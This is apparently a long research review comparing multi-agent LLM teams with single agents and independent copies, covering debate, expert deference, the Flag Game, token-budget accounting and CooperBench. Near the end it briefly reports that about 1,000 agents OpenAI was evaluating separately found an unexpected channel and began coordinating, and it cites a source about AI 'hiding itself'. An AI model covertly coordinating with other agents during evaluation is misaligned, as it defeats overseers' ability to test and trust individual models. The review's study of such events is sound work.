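The result depends on copies counting answers without judging the arguments. If a right answer tends to be more convincing, the average rises. In the example, giving right answers double weight raises the average from 0.6 to about 0.63 in one step. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that debate improves the average belief if copies state their confidence and that confidence correlates with being right. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) presents the martingale result alongside another proof that interaction does better than a majority vote under different conditions. Choi and colleagues themselves improved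 debate by changing the procedure so that right answers were more likely to survive.

Whether debate helps thus depends on whether a copy can recognise a better argument than its own. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) argues that training for debate can develop this ability. The small models in Choi and colleagues' main tests seem to have had little of this ability, and stronger models may have more. When the researchers tested a larger, 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, debate worked better, but voting still accounted for most of the gain.

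### Averaging away the expert

In a debate, all the copies have the same information. A team has more to gain when one member knows something the others don't. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested this with exercises that psychologists use to study human groups. In one, the team ranks 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash landing on the Moon. Four agents discussed the ranking for four rounds, one of whom had received the official experts' reasoning about every item. The agents were all Claude 3.5 Haiku, all GPT-4o-mini, or two of each.

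The expert agent did much better alone than the team did with its help. The table shows how much larger the team's ranking error was than the expert's.

| Exercise | Team not told who the expert was (%) | Team told (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Moon landing | +79 | +82 |
| Lost at sea | +56 | +59 |
| Choosing a student president | +99 | +74 |

Telling the team which agent was the expert made no clear difference, given standard errors of 8 to 19 points. Human groups usually do about as well as their expert once they know who it is. The agents therefore had trouble using the expertise, even when they knew who had it.

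Transcripts suggest that teams fell behind their expert because the other agents sought compromises instead of deferring. In one discussion, the expert explained why a heater should not move up the list, and another agent then proposed putting it eighth. Teams fell further behind their expert when agents proposed such compromises more often, and did better when agents deferred more often. Both correlations were significant in two of the three exercises. Pappu and colleagues suspect that training models to be agreeable is part of the cause, but they did not compare these models with versions that lacked this training.

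The gap also grew as teams went from two to four to eight members, as it would if members simply averaged their rankings. If the expert correctly ranks an item second and three others rank it tenth, the average is eighth, and with seven others it is ninth. Averaging also offers some protection against sabotage. When the researchers gave one member the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, the results hardly changed.

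A second experiment used stronger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and five sets of 100 questions. It produced the paper's best-known finding, that teams fall 6.3 to 41.1% short of their best member. The "best member" is chosen separately for each question, with knowledge of the right answer. The shortfall is smaller when teams are compared with the single best model.

| Method | MMLU Pro (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | SimpleQA (%) | Humanity's Last Exam (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
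|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 86.5 | 78.0 | 52.0 | 29.0 | 73.5 |
| Team, not told who the expert was | 86.0 | 76.0 | 51.0 | 28.0 | 63.0 |
| Team, told for each question | 86.0 | 83.0 | 60.0 | 36.0 | 75.0 |
| At least one model right | 91.8 | 88.8 | 62.3 | 47.5 | 79.0 |

When the teams were not told which model was most expert on each question, they did about as well as their best model on four sets of questions and clearly worse on the fifth, which was mathematics problems. When they were told, they did better than the best single model on four of the five sets. Real teams seldom have that information, and even with it these teams missed many questions that one member had answered correctly.

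### The Flag Game

A team faces another problem when each member sees only part of the evidence and nobody is the expert. In *Flag Game*, Pavlova and Tanaka (2026), of NTT Research and Harvard, built a small test of this problem. They cite a July 2026 incident in which a few OpenAI agents wrongly concluded that a scoring program would read their transcripts, and the belief spread to other agents through a message board. It is hard to reconstruct who knew what in such a case, but in the Flag Game the experimenters decide what each agent sees.

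The software picks one of 28 national flags and shows each agent a different piece covering a sixteenth of the flag's area. In the main version, the software repeatedly picks a speaker and a listener at random. The speaker names a country and gives a one-sentence reason, and the listener remembers the last eight messages it received. Pavlova and Tanaka ran about 40 games with GPT-4o at each group size from 4 to 128. The average share of agents with the right answer was highest at 16 agents and fell in larger groups.

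The table shows how the games ended. The ranges cover stricter and looser definitions of agreement. Under the standard definition, a group agrees if at least 85% of agents name the same country, and is split if at least two countries are named by 25% each.

| Agents | Agreed on the right flag (%) | Agreed on a wrong flag (%) | Split into camps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50–53 | 26–34 | 13–24 |
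| 16 | 50–53 | 0–11 | 18–45 |
| 64 | 37–42 | 0–5 | 34–55 |
| 128 | 38–41 | 0 | 57–59 |

The shift from wrong agreement to split groups is large and holds under every definition. The exact position of the peak is less certain, because with 40 games a result near 50% has a standard error of about eight percentage points, and groups of 4 agreed on the right flag as often as groups of 16.

Pavlova and Tanaka attribute the camps to the kinds of evidence in the group. Some pieces identify the right flag, some point to a rival, and many fit several countries. For example, the black stripe on Yemen's flag distinguishes it from Austria's, but a piece showing only red and white looks Austrian. Agents with a distinctive piece mostly keep their opinion, while the others tend to copy what they hear.

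Suppose a fifth of the pieces identify the right flag and a twentieth point to one particular wrong flag. A group of 4 has a 41% chance of containing no agent with decisive evidence for the right flag, so it may agree on a wrong one by accident. In a group of 16, that chance falls to 3%, and the chance that no agent has misleading evidence is 44%. In a group of 64, at least one agent has misleading evidence 96% of the time. Agents with conflicting evidence then keep repeating their arguments, and the undecided agents split between the two flags.

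This theory explains the camps better than it explains the fall in accuracy. In its simplest version, where undecided agents are equally ready to believe either side, the average share of right answers never falls as the group grows. A peak in accuracy appeared, at 32 agents, only when the researchers used the mix of evidence measured in each game and assumed that undecided agents leaned towards the truth.

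Instructions and organisation also changed the results. When all eight agents could see everyone's current guess, 54% of answers were right if the prompt told agents to treat those guesses as weak evidence, and 81% if it called them strong evidence. When agents exchanged private messages in pairs, they did best if told to give others' messages somewhat more weight than their own view, and worse if told to rely on them heavily. The right amount of trust therefore depended on how the agents communicated. When a manager who saw only the reports made the decision, GPT-5.4 was right 57% of the time and GPT-4o about 48%.

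*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) also found that behaviour in a simple coordination game did not change in proportion to group size, and that the pattern differed between models. Size also affects how easily a group can correct itself. When Pavlova and Tanaka gave one agent in a group of eight a piece that clearly identified the flag, the share of right answers rose by 40 points on average. Giving the same piece to the same proportion of a group of 128, or 16 agents, raised it by only about 17 points.

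## Teams compared with independent copies and with one long run

Because teams usually use more tokens than single agents or independent copies, a higher score does not prove that teamwork helps. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), for example, 45 coordinating agents found 266 software vulnerabilities, while independent agents found 21. But the coordinating team used four times as many tokens and searched more of the code. Within the same parts of the code, both methods used a similar number of tokens per vulnerability.

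### Counting what a team spends

Suppose five agents debate a question for three rounds, with a prompt of 500 tokens and answers of 500 tokens. They write 15 answers, each of which takes 1,000 tokens including the prompt, for a total of 15,000. In the second and third rounds, each agent also reads the latest answers of the other four, which adds 2 × 5 × 4 × 500 = 20,000 tokens. The debate therefore uses as many tokens as 35 independent attempts, so comparing it with a vote among only five copies would unfairly favour the debate.

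Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives the general formula. If K agents debate for T rounds, the same tokens would pay for

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

independent attempts, where r is the answer's share of the tokens in one attempt (0.5 in the example). The paper also sets out what a comparison can prove. To show that communication helps, a team must beat an alternative with at least as large a budget. To show that it doesn't, an alternative with an equal or smaller budget only has to do as well.

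Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied this reasoning to nine published studies. A team beat a single answer from one copy in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those it did no better than several independent samples combined. Choi and colleagues' debates showed this pattern on average. In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that automatically designed teams consistently did worse than a vote among independent chains and cost up to ten times as much. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's counts don't show how often teams help in general.

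By contrast, debate and mixture-of-agents did slightly better than voting in the matched-budget test by Wunderlich and colleagues. Wunderlich and colleagues matched estimated running time and used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, while Sajjadi Mohammadabadi matched tokens and used an 8-billion-parameter one on the same benchmark. With the smaller model, debate scored 56.7% and voting 58.1%, a difference well within the margin of error, and mixture-of-agents was 7.2 points behind voting. The results may differ because the larger model was better at merging answers.

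Researchers also differ in what they hold equal. Some fix the total number of tokens or steps, so a team has to divide one agent's allowance among its members. Others give every member a full allowance and compare the team with the same number of independent copies. A team can do worse than a single agent in the first comparison and still do better than the independent copies in the second.

### One allowance, divided among a team

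Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, made teams divide one agent's allowance. They limited the reasoning tokens, not counting prompts and final answers, and gave the same total to a single agent and to five kinds of team:

- **Sequential:** a planner splits the question into steps, and each worker passes its result to the next.
- **Subtasks:** workers solve separate parts of the question in parallel.
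- **Roles:** two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic each work on the whole question.
- **Debate:** two agents answer and then criticise each other.
- **Ensemble:** several agents answer independently, and a judge picks one answer.

In the first four designs, a final agent combines the results. The questions came from FRAMES and MuSiQue, two benchmarks that require linking several facts. The four models were Qwen3-30B, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over all four models and both benchmarks.

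| Token limit | Single agent | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

A limit of 100 tokens leaves no room for useful reasoning. At every higher limit the single agent had the best average, but its lead over the best team shrank from 3.0 points at 1,000 tokens to 0.3 at 10,000. In some cases a team did better. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue and a limit of 5,000 tokens, for example, debate scored 47.0% and the single agent 41.9%. A single agent prompted to consider several interpretations before answering scored 45.5%, so much of debate's lead there may have come from thinking for longer.

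The single agent often stopped far below the token limit. With a limit of 1,000 tokens on MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote fewer than 300 tokens alone and about 500 in the sequential team. The single agent did well with less computation, but the test doesn't show how well it would have done if it had used all 1,000 tokens. The test also used multi-hop questions, on which teams have the least to gain according to Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' theory, because each fact determines which one to look up next.

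### What handoffs lose and what they filter out

Tran and Kiela explain their results with an argument about information. Let Y be the right answer, C everything a single agent has in its context, and M the messages that one member of a team writes from C for another. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. This is the data processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory. An agent that has C could write the messages M itself and then answer exactly as their reader would. The best possible use of C therefore can't produce more errors than the best possible use of M.

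The theorem applies only if the single agent has everything the team has. It doesn't apply when the material is too large for one context window, or when each member finds something different. The theorem also covers only information, not the work of using it. The statement of a mathematical conjecture already determines whether it is true, so no message can add information about the answer, but a proof may still take years of work, which communication can help to organise.

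A real model may also use its context badly. Tran and Kiela tested this by replacing part of the context with random tokens, using Qwen3-30B on MuSiQue with a limit of 1,000 tokens. The single agent did better than the sequential team with 30% of the text replaced, and clearly worse with 70%. When they deleted text or added irrelevant sentences instead, the team never gained a clear lead. A team seems to help most when misleading text is hard to tell from the rest.

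On MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 72 questions correctly only as a team and 124 only as a single agent. In the transcripts, the team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities. This sometimes led it to an answer the single agent missed, but more often the team drifted away from the question.

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, argue that Tran and Kiela describe only one side of this trade-off. A short handoff loses useful details, but it also removes clutter that could confuse the next worker. They write the gain from a handoff as

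gain = history removed − β × useful information lost

where β is larger for models that can make good use of a long history. They didn't measure β directly, but the formula predicts that stronger models gain less from handoffs.

To test this, they compared a team with a single agent that followed the same plan but kept its whole history. The table shows the team's lead, in percentage points, on three of the six measures.

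| Benchmark | What the next worker needs | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | An object's location | +19.4 | +15.7 | +2.3 |
| WorkBench | Exact names, times and earlier outputs | −0.5 | −8.6 | −1.4 |
| TravelPlanner, hard constraints | Details of the whole itinerary | +1.7 | +16.1 | −23.3 |

The comparison somewhat overstates the teams' advantage, because following the plan often made a single agent worse. On ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-27B scored 89.5% as a team and 90.3% as an ordinary single agent, so the team's 2.3-point lead over a single agent following the plan disappears. The weakest model did gain from working as a team, scoring 54.5% compared with 36.6% as an ordinary single agent.

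### Gains and losses by type of task

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, also made teams divide a fixed allowance, but their agents used tools and acted over many steps. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as single agents and in four kinds of team: independent agents, agents under an orchestrator, peers that discuss, and a hybrid of the last two. To keep the totals equal, they let a single agent take more steps than each member of a team. The table shows average success and the relative change for the best and worst kinds of team.

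| Task | Single agent (%) | Best kind of team (%) | Change, best team | Change, worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | 63.1 | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8 | 34.7 | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9 | 66.4 | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4 | 35.0 | +2% | −19% |
| Software issues | 52.2 | 51.1 | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8 | 34.6 | −39% | −70% |

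The average change over all tasks and kinds of team was −0.3%. The best kind of team also varied by task, with discussion among peers best for web research and an orchestrator best for finance, which makes it harder to choose the best one in advance.

In the financial tasks, one agent could study company filings while others looked at news or operations, and the orchestrator then combined their reports. A single agent had to study these subjects in turn and ran out of steps before covering them in depth. The Minecraft tasks did not divide into separate parts like these. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and crafted the item. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

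Coordination also used up tokens. A single agent took about 7 turns per task, compared with 28 for a team with an orchestrator and 44 for a hybrid team. Because the total number of tokens was fixed, the teams' turns had to be shorter.

Kim and colleagues concluded from these results that, as a rule of thumb, teams tend to help when a single agent succeeds on less than about 45% of tasks and to hurt when it succeeds on more. The rule correctly predicted whether the best kind of team would gain or lose in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. On office work, however, a single agent scores above the threshold, and the best team still gained slightly. The study also has just six benchmarks, and the evidence for the effect behind the rule was only suggestive after a correction for testing many effects at once. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) adds that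 the agents in all six benchmarks work without a user, so the rule may not apply to conversations.

Kim and colleagues' independent teams differ from best-of-N because the software only joined the members' outputs together, without a vote or a test to pick the best. The teams' poor results therefore don't show that communicating teams do better than independent copies with a good way of choosing among their answers.

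### Agents that build on one another's discoveries

*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with the best result from the same number of independent agents. Every agent had a full allowance.

All members of a team have the same model, tools and instructions, and none is in charge. Each has its own context and scratch folder, but they share a file system and a log that agents can add to but not rewrite. An agent starts by claiming a numbered slot and announcing an approach that differs from those already claimed. Then it posts its findings, failures and measured scores for the others to use. The instructions tell agents to adopt another's approach only after seeing a clearly better result, and to keep one variation of their own.

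The main test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of grid games without instructions. Players have to work out the controls, the rules and the goal, and each game has six to ten levels. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which alone solved fewer than 1% of the games. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra succeed easily, so a team of them would have had little room to do better. The table shows results for the 25 public games.

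| | Three agents | Five agents |
|---|---|---|
| Games solved by a team (%) | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Games solved by the best of as many independent agents (%) | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Independent agents needed to match the team | 13 | 33 |
| Tokens those agents would use, compared with the team | 3.8 times | 4.9 times |

The whole difference in the number of games solved comes from four games. Park and colleagues ran 64 trials of each game with one agent and 20 trials of each with teams of five.

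| Game | Successes in 64 single trials | Best of five independent agents (%) | Team of five (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LP85 | 0 | 0 | 65 |
| FT09 | 6 | 39.9 | 100 |
| AR25 | 1 | 7.8 | 20 |
| SB26 | 1 | 7.8 | 15 |
| The other 21 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

LP85 and FT09 account for about 87% of the team's lead. On these two games, a difference between 0 out of 64 and 13 out of 20 is very unlikely to be chance. Teams of five also got further on average in 18 of the 25 games and less far in the other seven, so some benefit extended to games that nobody finished.

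The figure of 33 independent agents is much less certain. With 33 agents, FT09 would almost certainly be solved, and AR25 and SB26 would each have a 52% chance, since one of the 64 trials on each game succeeded and 33 is about half of 64. LP85 would still have no chance. The 33 agents therefore match the team's average by doing better on two games and much worse on another. Without the single successes on AR25 and SB26, no number of independent agents drawn from these trials would have matched the team.

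Teams of five wrote about 24 million output tokens, nearly twice as many as five independent agents. The games limit only actions, so agents could reason and write messages freely. The extra tokens don't explain the whole gain, because above a solve rate of 1%, five independent agents needed about twice as many tokens as the team to reach the same rate. Below about 400,000 output tokens per agent, the independent agents did better, because the benefits of coordination had not yet made up for the tokens the team spent on it.

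### One agent with the whole team's budget

A single agent might also do better with as many actions as the whole team, so Park and colleagues gave one agent five times the usual number on LP85 and SB26. Its success rate on the harder levels of LP85 never rose above 10%, and it never finished SB26. Teams finished LP85 in 65% of trials and SB26 in 15%. A single agent may keep acting on a wrong idea of the rules, while a team can test several ideas and abandon those that fail.

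They then gave each member of the team a fifth of the usual actions, so that five agents together had one agent's allowance. The team never got past the first level of LP85 or the third level of SB26, and did worse than a single agent with the same total. The same agents with the same instructions thus did better or worse than one agent depending on the budget. But both games were chosen because communication helped on them, so the team's advantage over one long run may be smaller elsewhere.

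### Packing shapes and shrinking a classifier

Park and colleagues also tested agents on two research problems in which the agents can measure their progress. In polyomino packing, agents write a program that fits shapes made of unit squares into the smallest possible rectangle. A scorer runs the program on 70 hidden cases and measures how densely it packs the shapes, with 1 as a perfect score. In the other, agents write the smallest possible program that recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST collection with at least 99.4% accuracy.

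| Problem and model | Time limit | Best independent run | Best team run | Previous best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing, Sonnet 4.6 | 3 hours | 0.883 (60 runs) | 0.945 (20 teams of three) | 0.894 |
| Packing, Sonnet 4.6 | 72 hours | 0.891 (12 runs) | 0.910 (2 teams of four) | 0.894 |
| Packing, Opus 4.6 | 72 hours | 0.893 (12 runs) | 0.922 (2 teams of four) | 0.894 |
| Digit classifier, GPT-5.6 Sol | 96 hours | 3,160 bytes (4 runs) | 1,957 bytes (team of four) | 2,461 bytes |

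In the three-hour test, 60 single agents and 20 teams of three had the same total working time. In the 72-hour tests, the single agents had more total working time than the teams. The teams still produced all the best results, and their classifier was 20% smaller than the best human-made one.

These are the best runs from a small number of trials, so they are weak evidence of how a typical team would do. The three-hour Sonnet team scored higher than either kind of 72-hour team, so luck evidently matters a lot, and two teams are too few to measure its effect.

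The logs give better evidence that communication contributed. In the three-hour packing run, one agent suggested placing each piece where it touches the most occupied squares, but its version was slow. A second agent rebuilt the method from the message, without reading the code, and made it fast enough to compare every rotation of each piece, which took the score past 0.90. A third agent then also counted contact with the walls of the box. Other teams considered the same search but couldn't make it run within the time limit, so a team also needed an agent that could improve the shared idea.

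The classifier developed in a similar way. The first agent found a compact network that reused one set of filters nine times, and within ten minutes the other three had adopted it. They then shrank different parts. Later, the first agent had a version of 1,993 bytes, larger than the team's record of 1,970. Best-of-N would have discarded that version, but the agent combined it with another member's final layer and reached 1,959 bytes. Reordering the stored values then brought it down to 1,957.

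*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) repeated the comparison with a different model, Qwen3.8-27B, and 12 hours per agent. One team of ten did better than the best of ten independent agents on 8 of 12 tasks and worse on the other 4. For teams of two to nine, the average team was ahead in 48 of 65 combinations of task and team size. So the advantage extends beyond Park and colleagues' three problems, though not to every task.

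### Why a series of checked steps favours teams

Park and colleagues explain their results with a simple model they call verified progress sharing. Suppose a task requires three discoveries in order. Agent A would need 1, 5 and 2 hours for them, and agent B would need 4, 1 and 3, so each would take 8 hours alone. If they share each discovery as soon as one of them makes it, they need 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 hours. In general, a team's total time is the sum of the fastest times for each step, while independent agents take as long as the fastest one needs to complete every step itself.

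The gap widens with the number of steps. Suppose a task needs ten discoveries, each taking one agent a day on average, with the same chance of success at every moment. Five agents have four days each. If they work independently, the chance that at least one finishes is about 4%, compared with 99.5% for a team that shares every discovery. The task resembles the long trails of references that no number of isolated readers could shorten, but here several agents can search for each discovery in parallel.

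The model assumes that agents recognise a real discovery, share it without overhead and then keep searching independently. If the five agents converge on the same ideas and search only as effectively as two independent agents, the team's chance falls from 99.5% to 28%. The instructions to claim different approaches and keep a variation are meant to prevent this. If the task has only one step that the agents can check, the model predicts no advantage.

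That may be why the team had no advantage over two independent attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. A single attempt with Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 52.5% of the tasks, and a team of two succeeded on 60.7%. At least one of two independent attempts succeeded on 62.4%. The official test runs only after the agents have stopped, and the checks they can run earlier often cover just part of the task. In one task, the public check for an email list tested subscribing but not unsubscribing or delivering announcements.

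The result is weak evidence either way, because it rests on two team runs and four single runs. The comparison also favours the independent agents, because each pair is scored by the better of its two results on the official test, whereas the team had to submit one result. Without that test, someone using two independent agents would have to choose between their results and would sometimes choose wrongly.

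### Reconciling the results

The budget per agent explains much of the disagreement. In Kim and colleagues' tests, a whole team had about 4,800 reasoning tokens per task. That gives each member of a team of four roughly 1,200, hardly enough to explore an idea and explain it to the others. In Park and colleagues' games, teams took the lead only after each agent had written about 400,000 output tokens. When Park and colleagues cut their agents' budgets to a fifth, they found the same kind of loss as Kim and colleagues.

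A verifier matters when agents have to choose between competing ideas. Without one, Pappu and colleagues' teams compromised between an expert's ranking and the rankings of members who knew less. The packing teams had no reason to compromise, because the score showed which program was better. But a team doesn't need such a score if it only has to combine its members' results. In financial analysis, a report on filings and a report on news are both useful, so the orchestrator doesn't have to choose between them.

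Teams can therefore also gain when the work is separable, as in finance, because they can cover more ground with the same total budget. When progress can be checked, agents can help one another on a problem that nobody knows how to divide. Neither applied to the Minecraft tasks, because the single agent already knew the few steps it had to take.

Teams have the most difficulty beating a single agent when all the evidence fits in one context. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave each of five agents only part of the evidence about four candidates. The evidence that all five saw favoured a wrong candidate, while the facts divided among them favoured the right one. The debating agents chose correctly in 18.2% of cases, less often than random guessing. A single agent with all the evidence was right in 92.5% of cases and used about a thirtieth of the tokens. The debating agents rarely mentioned all their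 facts, so the decisive evidence often did not reach the others.

Anthropic found a similar gap with stronger models in groups of four. With most models, the groups chose correctly in 17 to 36% of cases, compared with nearly 100% for a single agent with all the facts. But groups of Claude Mythos 5, the strongest model, reached about 85%. Dividing evidence that would fit in one context is therefore a mistake for most models. When the evidence doesn't fit, a single agent can't reach nearly 100% accuracy, and a team may be the only practical choice.

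Sending more messages does not by itself improve a team's results. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) let every agent in a team message any other. Teams of the two stronger models scored no better with messaging, and teams of the weakest model scored 4 to 7 points lower. Most messages were status reports to a lead agent that would receive each worker's results anyway. In the packing and classifier runs, by contrast, agents used messages to share a method that others didn't have, along with a score that showed it was worth trying.

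Few tests have compared a team with one long run given the team's total budget. Park and colleagues did so on only two games, where the single run had the team's full action budget. In their packing and classifier tests, the single runs had the same time limit as each team member. A single agent given four or five times as long might catch up on some of these problems, although the packing scores had almost stopped rising by the end of 72 hours. The user would also have to wait several times longer than for a team, even if the final results were equal.

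## Whether reasoning learned alone carries over to teamwork

Most of the models in these comparisons had no known training in teamwork. When their teams did badly, the cause may have been that lack of training or a limit of teams in general. If reasoning skills learned alone carry over to teamwork, teams should improve whenever single agents do. If they don't, the copies will need to be trained together.

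### What a lone reasoner brings to a team

Breaking up a problem and catching mistakes help a model whether it works alone or in a team. Summarising does too, because a note on its own work resembles a handoff to another copy. When ByteDance's researchers trained a model to write and judge programs as separate tasks, it did nearly as well at the full procedure as a model trained on that procedure.

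Copies also have an advantage over people who have just met. Because they have the same weights, they tend to use the same vocabulary, lay out files the same way and use task lists for the same purpose. A note that is clear to one copy will probably be clear to the others.

Recent agents can organise themselves to some extent. In its search for software vulnerabilities, Anthropic told the independent agents where to look but let the coordinating agents decide for themselves. The coordinating agents built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of vulnerability. Anthropic adds that coordination gets much harder when agents depend on one another's work. In a search for bugs, an agent that misses one doesn't harm the other agents' work.

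Ethan Mollick, who teaches and studies management, writes in One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm* that organising work is one more thing AI can learn to do. He says he was wrong to expect that people would have to design groups of agents as carefully as they design companies. But developers rarely publish how they train their models, so good teamwork in a recent product doesn't show whether the model learned it alone or with others.

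### Conversations inside a single chain

Another argument for carry-over is that a single chain may already work like a group discussion. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary chat models on 8,262 problems. A language model judged whether each text they produced contained questions with answers, changes of viewpoint, conflicts between viewpoints, or attempts to reconcile them. After adjustment for length, questions with answers appeared 34.5 percentage points more often in DeepSeek-R1's texts than in those of DeepSeek-V3, a chat model built from the same base. Changes of viewpoint were 21.3 points more common, and attempts at reconciliation were 19.1 points more common.

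To test whether this style helps, the researchers altered the internal activity of a small model derived from R1. They targeted a feature, or pattern of activity, that tends to appear with words that mark surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!". Strengthening it while the model worked on 1,024 Countdown puzzles raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%. Pushing the activity in the opposite direction lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

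Researchers trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on Countdown. Correct answers made up 90% of the reward and the right format 10%, and conversation earned no reward. Over 250 training steps, accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%, and the model asked and answered more questions and set more viewpoints against each other. Models that had first imitated written dialogues learned faster than models that had imitated monologues about the same problems. After 40 steps, the Qwen model that had imitated dialogues scored about 38%, and the one that had imitated monologues scored about 28%.

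In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) build a broader claim on this study, which two of them co-wrote. They argue, without new experiments, that reasoning has again emerged as a social process, this time through reinforcement learning, and that more powerful AI will come from richer societies of agents. They also note that today's models produce only one conversation, while effective human groups have hierarchy, specialisation and a division of labour. They want developers to design such structures deliberately.

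The experiments support the idea that questioning and disagreeing help a model reason. It's less clear that conversation causes the improvement, because strengthening the surprise feature also made the model check its results about six more times per puzzle. Expressions such as "wait" and "oh" may simply accompany a search for mistakes.

The study didn't test separate agents, and the voices in a chain avoid most of the difficulties such agents have. The voices share one context window and only one writes at a time, so each has access to everything the others have written, and no message arrives late. Reconciliation, which a team needs when its members disagree, hardly increased during the reinforcement learning.

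### Noam Brown's account of training

OpenAI's experience suggests that training a model to reason alone can hinder teamwork. Patel interviewed Noam Brown about the company's multi-agent systems in September (*Noam Brown*, 2026). According to Understanding AI, Brown said in the interview that messages from other agents had disrupted the reasoning of earlier models, which had learned to reason alone. On another podcast, he called multi-agent behaviour "a very difficult thing to train".

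A plausible reason is that a model trained alone has little in its context except the problem, its own text and the output of its tools, so a message from another agent is an unfamiliar interruption. Hu and colleagues observed that models trained alone often ignored other copies' programming results and started again, which fits this explanation.

OpenAI now trains its models partly in environments with other agents, where they can message each other and pursue goals together. Brown describes the design in an interview, published in Chinese translation as *OpenAI推理之父最新访谈！数学只是多智能体时代的开胃菜* (程, 2026). In systems with an orchestrator, the subagents usually can't talk to one another, and one that doesn't understand its task has to either guess or return a question instead of a result. OpenAI instead built in as little structure as possible. Any agent can call a tool that writes a message into another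 agent's context, and the agents work out for themselves how to use it.

Brown remembered an exchange in which one agent announced an answer and a second objected that it had got a different one. They compared their reasoning until they agreed, and one then told the rest of the team that it had changed its answer. Checking a proof alone requires much of the same skill, but these agents had also practised with others.

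Brown worked on the training, but he gave no measurements of the distraction or of how much of it training removed. He attributed the improvement mainly to models becoming more general and powerful, which supports the case for carry-over. But OpenAI's models both became stronger and trained with other agents, so we can't tell from their success which change mattered more.

Patel suggested that the model behind the Navier–Stokes result had generalised from much easier problems with checkable answers, and Brown agreed. That is generalisation to a harder problem and probably to a larger team, but not from working alone to working in a team.

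Cooperative habits can also appear where developers don't intend them. 许, in *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！OpenAI核心研究员：除了自我进化，更可怕的是AI正学会“隐藏自己*, reports that about 1,000 agents OpenAI was evaluating separately found an unexpected way to communicate and began to coordinate. In 许's account, Brown suspects that they had learned to cooperate with any agent they met, because every encounter in training had been highly cooperative. If he is right, teamwork learned in training carries over to new situations, and agents that cooperate in a test of individual agents may have learned to do so in teams.

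### CooperBench

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much less often models succeed when they have to share a job. The benchmark has 652 programming tasks from 12 open-source projects. Each task is to add two features to the same code, such as a way to modify images and a way to back them up. The features are compatible, but in 77% of tasks the reference solutions change overlapping code.

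In the paired condition, each agent receives one feature and works on its own copy of the project. The agents can message each other at any time, but neither can see the other's files. Each message appears in the recipient's prompt at its next step. Software then merges the two sets of changes and runs the tests for both features. A small model resolves trivial conflicts such as differences in indentation. In the solo condition, one agent adds both features.

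Pairs of GPT-5 agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent working alone. Success rates fell less for two small Qwen models, but theirs were already low when working alone. The drop was largest on tasks of medium difficulty.

In a test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each added agent also brings a feature that must pass its tests, some decline is inevitable. At the per-feature success rate implied by the pairs' score, features that succeed or fail independently would give 57% for three agents and 47% for four. On these assumptions, coordination accounts for only the part of the fall below those figures.

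Agents used up to a fifth of their steps on messages, but this didn't significantly improve any model's success rate. The messages did reduce merge conflicts. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, 29.4% of attempts ended in a conflict, compared with 51.5% otherwise. Agents that avoided conflicts also mentioned more line numbers and file names. But two agents can agree on who edits which lines and still write code that doesn't work together. In one case, they divided up the lines but never discussed the parameter values that both features needed.

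The researchers read 50 failed attempts closely and assigned a cause to each.

| Cause | Share (%) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong expectations about the other agent's work | 42 | One agent announces where it will insert some code, and the other continues as if that code won't exist |
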